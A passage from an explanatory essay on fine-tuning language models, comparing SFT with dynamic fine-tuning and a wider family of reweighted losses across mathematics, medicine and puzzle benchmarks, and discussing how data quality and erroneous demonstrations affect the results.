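DFT also outperformed SFT at all four learning rates tested, so a badly chosen rate for SFT doesn't explain the gap. After DFT, the least probable training tokens were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let", so what DFT ignored was often a choice of wording rather than an error.

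On Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. DFT barely raises the probability of a token that starts at 0.001, whether that token is a wrong digit or part of a new fact.

### When the model already knows the subject

In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) place SFT and DFT in one family of losses:

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1-p^\alpha}{\alpha}, \qquad \text{push on the target's logit} = p^\alpha(1-p)$$

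As $\alpha$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the SFT loss, and at $\alpha = 1$ it has the same gradient as DFT. Larger values give improbable tokens even less weight. The best value depended on how well the model already predicted the training responses. The table gives average accuracy in mathematics and medicine, and the share of exactly correct answers for puzzles about figfonts, which draw large letters out of text characters.

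| Task | Model | Average token probability before training | SFT | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Figfont puzzles | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0 |

On the puzzles, the DFT-style loss gives a typical token about a hundredth of the gradient it gets under SFT, so the model hardly starts to learn. Model size had a similar effect within a single task, general instruction tuning, where SFT did better for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and the DFT-style loss did better for the 14-billion-parameter one.

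In mathematics, the gain came mainly from ignoring improbable tokens. Plain SFT that left out tokens with a probability below 0.2 reached 38.2% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, slightly more than the reweighted loss. Training the 1.5B version on only the most predictable 10% of tokens worked better than training it on all of them. A model can't learn much new mathematics from tokens it already predicts, so these gains probably come from bringing out skills the model already has and avoiding damage to them.

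Li and colleagues suggest measuring the average token probability before choosing a loss. This is sensible and takes little compute, but an average can hide low probabilities on the tokens that matter. In a support ticket, the polite wording may be highly predictable while the product code is not. The average would favour DFT, and the model would then learn the wording but little of the code.

*Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea from tokens to whole demonstrations. The method computes each response's average loss per token and expresses it as $c$, the number of standard deviations above the batch average. It then multiplies the response's DFT loss by $e^{-\max(0,\,c)}$. Demonstrations with average or lower loss keep their full weight, while those one standard deviation above the average get a weight of 0.37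 and those two above get 0.14. Later in training, the method also replaces some persistently difficult responses with the model's own. It does not check that the replacements are correct, so it could swap a right answer for a wrong one.

The reported gains over DFT are hard to assess. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the paper gives an average of 33.4%, against 31.6% for DFT, but the five scores it lists average 36.7%. The SFT and DFT scores match those of Wu and colleagues exactly, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues copied them instead of rerunning the baselines. In their ablation, weighting demonstrations without replacing any improved on DFT by only 0.7 points.

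### Better data or a different loss?

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on better data, so their results allow a rough comparison on the same five tests:

| Training data | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 NuminaMath solutions | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| About 140,000 correct responses by the model itself | 24.0 | 35.4 |
| About 45,000 checked traces by DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2 | 38.2 |

Changing only the loss gained 13.6 points, while changing only the data gained 6.0 points with the model's own responses and 11.2 with the traces. The first two rows are the most comparable because they share a training setup and differ mainly in the number of examples. The third used three epochs and much longer responses. DFT's advantage shrinks from 13.6 to 11.5 to 9.0 points as the data improves, so the two changes partly fix the same problem. NuminaMath is also the source of the human solutions that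 made Qwen3-14B-Base worse in an earlier experiment, and DFT should help specialist mathematics models most.

In the card game where face cards change value, better data helped much more than changes to the loss. The penalties that Lin and colleagues added for moving away from the base model did little here, although they had helped with renamed Sokoban moves. When J, Q and K counted as 5, no penalty on the weights or the token probabilities raised Llama's accuracy above 18%, and the one that reached 18% cut accuracy under the training rule from 71% to 34%. On the same test, varied prompts had reached 64% and reasoning traces 91%, without lowering accuracy under the training rule. The penalised models trained for five epochs and the others for up to fifteen, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

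They did not test DFT, and its formula gives little reason to expect it to help there. DFT mainly weakens updates on tokens with low probability, and a pattern that every demonstration repeats soon becomes highly probable. For example, once the model writes 10 for a king with a probability of 0.9, the gradient on that token's logit has a size of 0.1 under SFT and 0.09 under DFT.

RobustFT, REALM, early stopping and LoRA have been tested on deliberately corrupted or naturally noisy labels, nearly always with short answers. The main experiments on DFT, the wider family of losses and the compatibility-based variant added no errors to the training data. Wu and colleagues suggest that DFT may work by ignoring noise, and Li and colleagues describe improbable tokens as acting like noise for a strong model, but neither claim establishes that the method withstands wrong demonstrations.

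How well DFT protects against errors in worked solutions probably depends on whether the error is local or structural. DFT gives little weight to a single wrong digit, because that digit is improbable. Havrilla and Iyer found structural errors far more harmful. With these, only the first wrong token is improbable, so DFT trains at nearly full strength on the lines that build on it.
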